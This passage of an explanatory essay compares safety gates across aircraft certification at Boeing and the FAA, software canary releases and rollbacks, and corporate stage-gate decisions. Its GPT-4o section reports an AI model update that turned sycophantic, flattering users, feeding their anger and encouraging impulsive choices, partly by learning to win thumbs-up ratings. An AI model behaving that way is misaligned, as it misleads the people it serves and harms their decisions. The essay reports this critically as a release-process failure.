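After investigating the MAX, the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that four Boeing employees with delegated authority had known about the ten-second test. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In 2015 one delegated reviewer had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2013 another had agreed with a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training.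 Boeing had a financial reason to avoid extra training, as it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions.

The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents detailing the change. Over the course of the project, the FAA had also increased the number of certification plans it delegated to Boeing from 28 to 79, out of 87. It approved the aircraft in March 2017. Much as with the shuttle's O-rings, some people in the organisation knew the relevant fact, but those who needed it to make the decision did not.

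On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots new instructions but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people.

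China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union did so the day after that. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March after seeing new evidence that the two flights had followed similar paths. An airliner needs FAA certification before it can carry passengers, but after that it can keep flying unless someone orders it grounded. The regulators who grounded the MAX first had less information than the FAA but did not wait for proof that the crashes had the same cause.

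The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. Before an aircraft could fly passengers again, the FAA required:

- new software that compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never overpowers a pilot pulling back on the controls
- a working alert when the two sensors disagree
- greater separation between certain wires to the tail
- revised emergency procedures and simulator training for pilots
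- a sensor test and a flight without passengers for each stored aircraft.

### For and against delegation

Under the FAA's delegation programme, Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing employees represents the agency in certification work. Around 2020 the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all delegated work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than a newly hired official would.

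The case against delegation is that these employees depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Before 2009, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers, who reported to it directly. Under the newer system, Boeing chose and managed these engineers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The factories had a similar problem. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), the FAA acknowledged that production staff at some Boeing sites were checking the quality of their own work, and that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

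The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 now requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot, and to keep it up to date. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. It also approves the individual members of a company's unit, and managers who interfere with them can face penalties. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the 2016 change, and the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption.

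The Act leaves most delegation in place, so it depends on reviewers being willing to speak up. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated its managers' opportunities to interfere with reviewers or retaliate against them. Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality* reports that the reviewers now have an independent reporting line, and that a growing share of them say in surveys that they can work free from interference. Boeing has not published the percentages, which makes the improvement harder to judge.

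The 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the MAX, received its type certificate in August 2026. The FAA (2026) said the review took almost a decade, and that the agency performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors.

The 2020 Act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system, but Congress exempted the unfinished MAX models on condition that Boeing made other improvements, including a better check on angle-of-attack readings. Boeing also asked the FAA for a temporary exemption for an engine anti-ice system that could overheat the engine inlet, proposing to rely on pilots to switch the system off in time. It withdrew the request in January 2024, and the MAX-7 has a redesigned system.

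### Flight tests in phases on the 777-9

Boeing's 777-9 first flew in January 2020. In May 2021 the FAA refused to let official flight tests begin, citing immature data and an incident in which a test aircraft pitched without a command from the pilots. The agency approved the first phase of those tests in July 2024, after Boeing had made more than 1,200 test flights of its own.

The FAA has since released the official tests in batches, which lets it withhold permission for one group of tests while Boeing continues with another. The phases have also given engineers time to find faults. In August 2024, a month after the first approval, Boeing found a failed part in the structure that connects an engine to the wing, and it stopped flying the test aircraft for several months. By July 2026, according to Boeing (2026), the programme had permission for phase 4B.

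Waiting for certification is expensive. Boeing (2025) reported a $4.9 billion charge in October 2025 after moving the first 777X delivery to 2027. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, blamed the certification process and said no new technical problems had been found, as FOX 13 Seattle (2025) reported. That could mean that the FAA was slow or that Boeing's evidence was not ready. A year later, Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported that Ortberg said the FAA had still not authorised the company to complete the tests. In November, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026) described certification as heading for another delay.

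### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit, called a door plug, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and left out four bolts when they closed it, and nobody had recorded the removal. Aviation Week's *Boeing’s New Traveled Work Process Is Key To Its Rate Ramp-Up Plans* reports that inspections after the repair missed the fault, and that the plug stayed on for 153 flights and came off on the 154th.

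The FAA issued the airworthiness certificate for that aircraft, having taken over the job from Boeing for all MAX aircraft in 2019. The plane therefore passed an independent final check with four bolts missing. The bolts belonged behind a cabin wall, where a final inspector could not see them, just as a building inspector cannot see steel inside concrete.

When the FAA began to return the task to Boeing, it also argued that letting Boeing issue some certificates would free FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA, 2025). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. Using eight months of data, the FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, and it returned the whole task to Boeing in July 2026. Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test delegation, because both sets of inspectors saw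 aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and the comparison could not reveal faults that both groups missed.

The accident also led to a limit on how fast Boeing could build the MAX. The FAA (2024) grounded 171 aircraft of the affected model, sent more inspectors to the factories and halted any expansion of production, which was capped at 38 aircraft a month. The condition for raising the cap was vague at first. According to Runway Girl Network (2025), the FAA had to be satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. Boeing and the FAA later agreed to track six measures every month, and AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, expected approval of an increase to be a formality once the numbers had been good for long enough.

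The measures are:

- the share of workers proficient in core skills
- hours spent correcting faulty parts from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
- parts shortages per day
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the assembly line
- defects found per aircraft shortly before delivery.

These are better criteria than a general promise to improve, but Boeing's public list omits the pass marks. Some of the measures also depend on workers recording what they do. For example, the missing record of the door plug's removal would have made the count of unfinished jobs look lower.

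Besides using the six measures, the FAA had its inspectors review the production lines before it raised the cap to 42 a month in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). They reviewed the lines again before the agency supported an increase to 47 in May 2026. Boeing had tried out the faster rate before the final review, according to a Seattle Times article carried by AviationPros. The trial gave the FAA some evidence about the proposed rate as well as the existing one. Ortberg said further increases would come in steps of five, about six months apart.

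The limit was still 47 in early December 2026, but Boeing was struggling to reach it consistently. CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* reported in October that Boeing needed longer than expected to show stable production at 47 and had put off the rise to 52 until the second half of 2027. Investigations and a strike also kept output below the cap for much of 2024. It is therefore hard to say how much of the improvement in quality came from the cap and how much from Boeing building fewer aircraft for other reasons.

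Boeing needs a new assembly line in Everett, Washington, to speed up production. In November, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the FAA had added the 737 to the Everett factory's production certificate. Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from the new line or increase its production rate.

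## Canary releases and automatic rollback in software

Boeing builds a few dozen 737s a month, and an FAA inspector can look at each one. Software changes too often for a person to inspect every release. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Rollback Is the Product* that the payments company Stripe released new versions of its payment software 5,978 times in a year, or about 16 times a day. Stripe's system automatically reversed 1,100 of those releases because they failed its checks. At that pace, a program has to decide whether each release goes ahead, while people write its rules beforehand and deal with the failures.

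### How a canary release works

A canary release applies a change to a small share of users or machines first and compares them with the rest. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, because gas overcame the birds before it overcame people. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, calls the group that gets the change the "canary" and the rest the "control".

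Suppose an online shop gets a million requests an hour, and a new version of its website has a bug that makes one request in five fail.

1. The release system sends 5% of the traffic to the new version and leaves the rest on the old one.
2. A program compares the two groups on a few measures, such as the share of requests that fail. The new version fails 20% of the time and the old one hardly ever. Across the whole site the failure rate is only about 1%, which staff could mistake for a bad afternoon, so the program has to measure the groups separately.
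3. If the first results are good, the system waits anyway, because some faults take time to appear. Graphite, a maker of programming tools, quotes Amazon's typical waits: at least one hour after the first machine, 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group.
4. If the measures stay within their limits, the system moves more traffic to the new version and compares again.
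5. If a measure crosses its limit at any point, the system puts everyone back on the old version and may alert an engineer.

If the system takes ten minutes to detect this bug and roll back the release, about 1,700 requests fail. If the shop had given the new version to everyone at once, about 33,000 would have failed in the same ten minutes.

The old and new versions have to run at the same time. If a shop replaces its whole site on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, most of the difference will come from the day of the week. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, because limits that are too strict produce false alarms, and engineers then ignore the canary or switch it off. Checking every minute also creates many chances for random variation to look like a real difference, a problem that drug trials handle with formal stopping boundaries.

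In this system, a release that passes keeps spreading by default, without anyone approving it, but there must first be enough evidence to judge it. Amazon's pipelines can require a minimum number of requests, such as 100 to one particular function, so that a release doesn't pass merely because traffic was low. At Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, every team must define in advance what counts as success or failure, how the release will spread, and what to do if it fails, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025).

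It is hard to measure how much canary releases help. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. The figure is a company's guess about its own service, but it is a reason to doubt that canaries catch most problems.

### Feature flags and regional rollouts

While a canary limits the share of traffic that gets a change, a regional rollout limits the places that get it, so a bad change brings down one group of data centres and the others keep working. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, avoids changing more than one isolated group of data centres in a region at once.

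A feature flag is a switch inside the program. Engineers install the new code everywhere with the feature turned off, then turn it on for some or all users. If something goes wrong, they turn it off without reinstalling the old version. The flag separates the decision to install the code from the decision to expose people to it, and a team can use a canary or a regional rollout for either.

A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 shows that a gradual rollout can miss a fault if the faulty code never runs during it. In a report quoted by Willison (2025), Google said the new code had gone out region by region without trouble. But the faulty part ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout. When one was made later, with some fields blank by mistake, it spread to every region within seconds and crashed the servers that read it. Google said a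 flag would have exposed the fault in its test environment, as reported in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

### How many sessions are enough

Suppose a fault occurs at random in one of every 100,000 sessions. If p is the chance of the fault in one session and n is the number of sessions in the canary, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 10,000 sessions, that chance is 9.5%, so the canary would miss the fault about nine times out of ten.

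The table shows what it takes to do better. The last column assumes a service with 10 million sessions a day that sends 1% of them to the canary.

| Sessions in the canary | Chance of seeing the fault at least once | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.4 hours |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 day |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 days |
| 460,000 | 99% | 4.6 days |

Dividing 3 by a fault's probability per trial gives roughly the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the canary release misses the fault, it will occur about 100 times a day once everyone has the new version.

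Even these numbers are optimistic unless someone recognises the fault on sight. A new fault often looks like a problem that already occurs. If the old version crashes once in 10,000 sessions, a canary of 300,000 sessions will have about 30 ordinary crashes, give or take five or six, so three extra crashes would not stand out. To detect a rise from 10 crashes per 100,000 sessions to 11, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss, the canary needs about 11 million sessions. At 100,000 a day, that would take almost four months.

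Few companies will wait four months for a change to a website, and they probably shouldn't. A canary release works well for finding common, obvious faults in minutes. For a rare fault that could kill someone, the team needs a different kind of evidence. Aircraft engineers, for example, calculate failure rates that no test flight could measure.

Waiting longer doesn't catch every harm either, because some appear only after any practical canary has ended. In April 2026 Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming agent, to three changes. One of them, an instruction to be less verbose, had made the agent write worse code. Anthropic had shipped at least one of the changes after several weeks of internal testing in which its evaluations showed no decline. It promised longer waits and gradual rollouts for such changes, but paddo points out that showing a change to 5%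 of users for six hours reveals nothing if the first sign of trouble is complaints three weeks later.

This arithmetic does not apply to deliberate attacks. A rate of one in 100,000 makes sense for accidents, which users run into by chance, but a security hole may do no harm in 10 million ordinary sessions and then do harm in every session of the first person who finds it. That person may not be in the canary group, and has no reason to attack during the test if waiting a day would give access to every machine.

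### The CrowdStrike update that went to everyone

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which gave the program new kinds of attack to look for, went to all customers at once, 10 to 12 times a day, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*.

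The files held only settings, so the company was right in a narrow sense not to regard them as code, but a program can crash on a setting it can't handle. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a template with 21 fields and a program that supplied values for only 20. During testing, and in the first few updates of this type, the rule for field 21 was to accept anything, so the program never tried to read its value. On 19 July 2024 a new update required something specific in field 21. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

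An automatic checker had passed the file because it too assumed there would be 21 values. The company had other reasons for confidence, including four earlier updates of the same type that had worked. Those successes were no evidence about box 21, much as 24 shuttle flights in warmer weather were little evidence about a launch in freezing weather.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and emergency services. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), Representative Eric Swalwell cited an insurance company's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

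CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for the rest, which already had the file on their disks. CrowdStrike's software loads early whenever Windows starts, so a crashed machine could crash again on restarting. Someone had to start it in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the file, as GeekWire reported. Customers' IT staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it. CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair three days later. By 29 July, the number of machines online with the affected software was back to about 99% of its usual level.

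A canary release would almost certainly have caught this fault, because any machine with the new file crashed the next time Windows sent the program a certain routine message. A few hundred machines and a short wait should have been enough.

In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (2024), Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike had added checks that the number of values matched, tested more kinds of input, made the program check data before using it, and hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. Rapid Response Content now goes out to progressively larger groups, with a wait after each one, and customers can choose when to receive it. Even with staging, the company still released 10 to 12 of these updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

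While the inner rings test a new defence, attackers can still use the technique it guards against on customers in the outer rings. That may be why the company had skipped staging for so long. But the danger of skipping it was not new. Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company, crashed its customers' machines with a faulty update in 2007 and then began releasing updates incrementally.

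### A kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare had the same gap. Its software releases passed through several gates, starting with its own employees, but changes to settings reached the whole network within seconds.

Cloudflare (2025) describes two changes it made on 5 December 2025, while hurrying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The first increased the amount of data its firewall could examine, and engineers released it gradually. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Since no customer depended on the tool, they made a second change to turn it off, using a kill switch that acted on every server at once.

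Nobody had used the kill switch on that type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in the older version of Cloudflare's software. Websites behind 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles began returning errors. The change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, which was fast, but by then there was no unaffected group left to protect. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11.

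The engineers had followed the written procedure for the kill switch. They used the careful route for the change that looked risky and the fast one for the change that looked trivial. That choice seems natural, but it led to the outage. An emergency stop is itself a change to a running system, and a team that has never tried it on a given part can't be sure what it will do there.

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage on 18 November, also caused by a settings file that spread everywhere, and had not finished the repairs it promised afterwards. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suggests that companies put off this work because releasing every setting gradually takes a lot of effort and nobody notices when it succeeds. By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that releases most of its internal settings in steps and reverses them automatically. If a server receives a file it can't read,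 it should keep using the last one that worked.

On one of its services, Cloudflare now releases changes to non-paying customers first. This makes commercial sense, but those customers take the first risk, usually without knowing it, whereas volunteers in a phase 1 drug trial must consent.

### GPT-4o and the users who liked it

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and found that it had become sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

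This update did go to a small group first. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company's automated tests generally looked good and that the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy by name, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the update because of the good test results and user response, despite the testers' unease.

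A larger canary release would have given OpenAI the same misleading result with more confidence. The trial used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and which of two answers people preferred. A sycophantic model can do well on both because people often prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, so the trial partly measured how well the model had learned to get good ratings.

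OpenAI's testers were there to catch problems the metrics didn't show, but their doubts had no formal weight. Roger Boisjoly had a similar problem before the Challenger launch, when he could not quantify his concern about the O-rings. The decision is easy to criticise in hindsight, though. If any tester's vague discomfort could stop a launch, OpenAI might release very little, and some of the discomfort would prove unfounded.

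OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users who want to give feedback. The new rule gives testers more influence, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide when an impression is strong enough to stop a release.

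### The case against freezes

After an outage, many companies temporarily freeze all releases. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), a summary of a talk by Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan of Netflix, argues that this often makes things worse. During the freeze, known bugs remain unfixed and security patches are delayed. Engineers keep writing code, so many changes go out at once when the freeze ends.

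Suppose a team makes 20 changes during a freeze, and each has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. If the team releases them together, the release has a one in three chance of containing at least one serious fault. Releasing them one by one would produce just as many faults on average, but the team would know which change caused each problem. If the combined release fails, the team has to search all 20 changes for the cause, and rolling back also removes 19 changes that may be fine, perhaps including a security fix. Changes can also interact. OpenAI's early assessment of the GPT-4o update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had caused the trouble together.

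Netflix replaced its blanket freezes with rules that depend on the service. The company classes each service by how critical it is and how far a failure would spread, and its release gates depend partly on how well engineers have tested the change. Teams can bypass a gate, but the system records each bypass.

The argument is a good one against long freezes that cover everything, but it is less convincing against a short freeze with a purpose. After the December outage, Cloudflare stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them, which seems sensible given that it had just broken a large part of the web twice in three weeks. The argument is also stronger for repairs than for new features, because delaying a repair leaves people with a fault they already have. Small, frequent releases are safer mainly because engineers can reverse them.

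### What nobody can roll back

Some changes cannot be rolled back, and paddo lists several, starting with changes to databases. If a new version deletes a column of customer addresses, reinstalling the old version does not restore them, and the old version may crash when it tries to read them. The usual precaution is to add the new column first, keep both for a while, and delete the old one only when nothing uses it.

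Rolling back software doesn't undo the emails and payments it has already sent, though the company can send an apology or ask for a refund. A company also can't pull back an app that people have installed on their phones, so app makers often ship risky features switched off. A kill switch works only if engineers built it in beforehand, since adding one during an outage would require another release.

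Delay can also make a reversible change irreversible. A new version may save data in a format that the old one can't read, and after a few days a rollback would lose everything customers have done since the change. In such cases, a longer canary gives the team more evidence but makes the change harder to roll back.

OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but the rollback could not undo that weekend's conversations or anything that people had done on the model's advice.

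## Why company stage gates seldom stop a project

Companies also use gates in their own product development, mainly to protect their money. At each gate, senior managers decide whether to fund the project's next stage. They can end the project without asking a regulator, but people who study these gates say managers seldom do, even when the evidence has turned against the product.

### Cooper's method

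Robert Cooper, a Canadian management professor, coined the term "Stage-Gate", which first appeared in print in 1988. Cooper's *The Stage-Gate Model* describes five stages that follow the search for ideas, with a gate before each one. The team takes a quick look at the market and the technology, builds a business case, develops a working prototype, tests it with customers, and launches the product.

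Suppose a company wants to sell a new coffee machine, and the project team has finished its business case. The team brings its deliverables to the gatekeepers, the senior managers who control the staff and money the project needs. The deliverables are documents the company specified in advance, such as customer research and a cost estimate. The gatekeepers check whether the team has done enough work to move on and whether the machine is still a good investment. They then choose one of four outcomes: go, kill, hold, or recycle, which means sending the project back for more work. A "go" comes with a budget, staff and a date for the next gate.

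Cooper compares funding a project through stage gates to poker, where the bets grow as the players see more cards. Each stage costs more than the last, but the company also knows more by then. The comparison only works if companies sometimes stop projects, as poker players sometimes fold.

Cooper cites one benchmarking study in which 88% of US firms that develop new products used the stage-gate method, and a later global survey in which about 54% of firms used it or something similar. He holds the trademark in Canada and Europe and has promoted the method for decades, so his claims about its benefits deserve some caution, but his complaints about how companies use it are more credible.

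### Gates that stay open

In an article about overcrowded development pipelines, Cooper writes that "the Kill option is rarely exercised". In many of the firms he has investigated, nobody ever intended to kill a project once it was under way, and the later gates were progress updates. He told the podcast Product Mastery Now, in *Winning at new products*, that nobody has the fortitude to say no, so the default is to do every project. The method is designed to halt projects by default, because a project needs a "go" to get its next budget, but many companies let projects proceed by default.

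A survey of 105 business units, summarised in the University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 4*, found that some businesses' gates were largely review points and rarely ended projects. Gupta, Smits and Weig (2017), in *Make milestones matter with ‘decision gates’*, write that companies rarely delay or halt funding at an ordinary gate. They are McKinsey consultants offering a replacement, so they have a reason to make ordinary gates look bad.

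Companies do seem to drop many projects. *How to Transform Your New-Product Development with AI* (Cooper, 2024) estimates that 30% of projects that enter development succeed, as do 60% of launched products. If both figures are right, only 50 of every 100 projects that enter development reach the market, and 30 of those succeed. The two figures may not describe the same firms, and neither Cooper nor the McKinsey consultants count how many gate meetings end in a refusal. But the complaint that gates seldom stop projects is easier to defend as a complaint about timing, because Cooper says companies often cancel projects only after spending a great deal on them.

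*Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) examines why stage gates seldom stopped projects at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker. Early in a project, too much was uncertain for anyone to show that a business case was wrong. Later, when better information was available, people were concentrating on finishing the phone and did not update the case. When somebody did revise a case downwards, the extra attention it received seemed to make cancellation less likely, perhaps because executives who take an interest in a troubled project try to rescue it. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns at a second company.

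### Experiments on throwing good money after bad

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for continuing to invest in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) reports the classic experiment. Business students played an executive who had to give $10 million of research money to one of a company's two divisions. They then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two.

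*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen which division to fund first gave it 64.8% of the new money if it had done badly and 46.0% if it had done well. The effect was weaker among students who had not made the first choice.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that the students could not tell which choice was right, because a struggling division might be a bad investment or might be the one that most needs research. They also reran the experiment with 365 students, using decisions about advertising and product design, and found little sign of escalation. In their first version, students reinvested 57.8% after bad news and 58.8% after good news.

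Later replications of Staw's result have been inconsistent, so it is a weak basis for a general law about managers. A 2021 replication with 365 people found that participants simply put more money into the more promising project. Another in 2022 had mixed results, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan was public before the data came in, found partial support.

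Later experiments gave people a choice with a right answer. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives whether to keep a failing new product. All 20 academic experts who were shown the financial information chose to stop. Among the executives, 14 of 41 kept the product in the control condition, and between 45% and 100% kept it in the other conditions. Because some kept it even in the control condition, part of their reluctance to stop may have had nothing to do with escalation.

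Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, gave 142 MBA students and mid-level managers a similar case to find out why. A company was considering a $2.5 million investment in machinery to make an improved truck valve, and an analyst's report made the launch look profitable. Two years later the market had grown faster than expected, but the valve's market share was well below forecast because of a production fault that nobody could correct. A new report showed that the company would make more by selling the equipment than by carrying on. Of the 130 people who had favoured the launch or probably would have, 68 (52%) chose to keep the valve.

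Some participants had made the launch decision themselves and knew that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. Others had only given their boss an anonymous opinion and then spent the two years on a different project. Many in the second group also kept the valve. Participants who had started with a high opinion of the valve judged the same disappointing market share less harshly. Those who did see a factor as worse than before tended to decide that it mattered less, although nothing in the new information suggested it did.

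Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that people's early optimism drives escalation more than their responsibility for the launch does. Their evidence that optimism matters is stronger than their evidence that responsibility matters less. People who had made the launch decision had about 2.3 times the odds of keeping the valve. After the researchers adjusted for what each person now believed about the valve's prospects, the estimate was still about 2.2, but it was no longer statistically significant. Responsibility isn't necessary for escalation, but a study of about 130 people is too small to show that it makes no difference.

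In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Jeffrey Schmidt and Roger Calantone had managers make a go or no-go decision at each stage of a hypothetical project. Managers were more committed to an innovative product than to a modest improvement on an old one. In a 2002 paper, Schmidt and Calantone reported that managers who had started a project were less likely to see that it was failing, and more willing to keep funding it, than managers who had taken it over. In a related experiment, 285 business people received identical feedback at three stages, and the same two effects appeared. It made no difference whether the feedback came from a credible source, which suggests that better reports may not fix the problem.

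### Why managers carry on

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined the results of more than 35 years of research in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. They found that people escalated their commitment to a failing project more when they were personally responsible for the first decision, had already spent more, and were closer to completing the project. Escalation therefore seems to have several causes, and a company that addresses only one of them probably won't solve the problem.

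Money already spent on a project, its sunk cost, influences even people who had no part in spending it. A manager who inherits a half-built system may feel that stopping would waste it. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, stronger for IT projects. Keil, Mann and Rai found in 2000 that software projects were best explained by a slightly different effect, in which people replace the goal of making money with the goal of finishing.

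A manager who fears blame may have good reason to continue a project that the company should stop. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) gives the example of a manager who buys expensive equipment and soon afterwards learns of a cheaper kind. Switching would save money, but it would reveal that the first choice was poor. If the boss can't see the alternatives, the manager can protect their reputation by saying nothing. This manager has read the evidence correctly, so training in how to weigh evidence would not help.

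Other pressures to continue come from the organisation. Cooper's list includes company politics, pressure from executives and "it's in the budget!" Once a company has assigned next year's money and engineers to a project, stopping it means finding the engineers other work. A launch date can also make a project harder to stop, as it did before the Challenger accident. So can a competitor's launch, a pressure that AI companies often face.

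### When carrying on is right

Economists would object that some of this persistence is rational. Suppose the company has spent £4 million on its coffee machine and needs another £1 million to finish it. It once expected to earn £8 million from the machine but now expects only £1.5 million. The company will lose money either way, but it should finish, because it loses £4 million if it stops now and £3.5 million if it finishes. If finishing cost £2 million, it should stop. The £4 million is already spent, so it doesn't affect either decision.

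Cooper proposes a productivity index, which divides a project's expected value by the work still needed to complete it. The index ignores past spending and normally rises as the remaining work shrinks. In his example, it falls in the seventh month of a one-year project because customers dislike the prototype and some tasks are taking too long. The drop triggers an immediate gate meeting.

This calculation is risky because the remaining cost is a forecast, usually made by people who want to continue. Suppose the coffee machine team spends its £1 million and then says it needs £1 million more. By the same calculation, the company should continue. If this happens three times, the company will have spent £4 million to finish a machine worth £1.5 million, and each decision will have looked right. Even if the company rightly ignores the money already spent, it has reason to doubt the next estimate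 when earlier ones were too low.

Continuing a project can also be rational when the company can still learn whether it will succeed. Suppose a different machine has a 30% chance of earning £6 million and a 70% chance of earning nothing, and costs £3 million to launch. Launching it now would lose £1.2 million on average. But a £500,000 customer trial would show whether the machine will earn the £6 million. If the company launches only after a good trial, it has a 30% chance of making £3 million, which averages £900,000, or £400,000 after paying for the trial.

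That result assumes the company really does stop after a bad trial. The table shows what happens if it doesn't always stop.

| How often the company stops after a bad trial | Average result of running the trial |
|---|---|
| Always | Gain of £400,000 |
| 80% of the time | Loss of £20,000 |
| Half the time | Loss of £650,000 |
| Never | Loss of £1.7 million |

If the company's managers let failing products continue as often as the participants in the valve experiment did, the company would lose about £700,000 on average, so it would do better to drop the machine without a trial. "Let's wait for more data" is therefore a good argument only in a company that has a record of acting on unfavourable results.

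A company that stops projects too readily will also lose some that would have succeeded. *Get fat fast* examines whether stage gates have this effect when teams usually underestimate the workload at the start. A project can then fall behind its plan because the plan was wrong, even though the product is fine.

These calculations include only the company's money. If the coffee machine might scald people, finishing it could be profitable but still wrong, so a safety gate needs its own criteria that a good business case cannot outweigh.

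### What makes a gate refuse

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested five ways to reduce escalation. Giving managers better information did not help much, and neither did having them set their own stopping rule at launch. According to Biyalogorsky and colleagues, some managers ignored the rule they had written. Having managers commit to a predetermined rule they had not written worked better. Bringing in a new person to make the second decision worked slightly better still, but none of the five removed the bias completely.

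People who set a rule for themselves may feel entitled to change it, which is a risk for any company that writes its own safety thresholds. At the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, by contrast, the limits on vibration were part of a licence, so Entergy had to stop and justify a new limit to its regulator.

The evidence that a new decision maker reduces escalation is fairly good but has gaps. Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones. In a 2002 study of commercial lending, changing the decision maker reduced escalation but did not end it. Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggest choosing someone with no prior beliefs about the project, but such a person may be hard to find in a company that has promoted it for two years. Cooper has suggested that an AI model trained on past projects could serve as a gatekeeper.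 Career concerns would not affect its decisions, but it would probably rely on estimates from the project's optimistic team.

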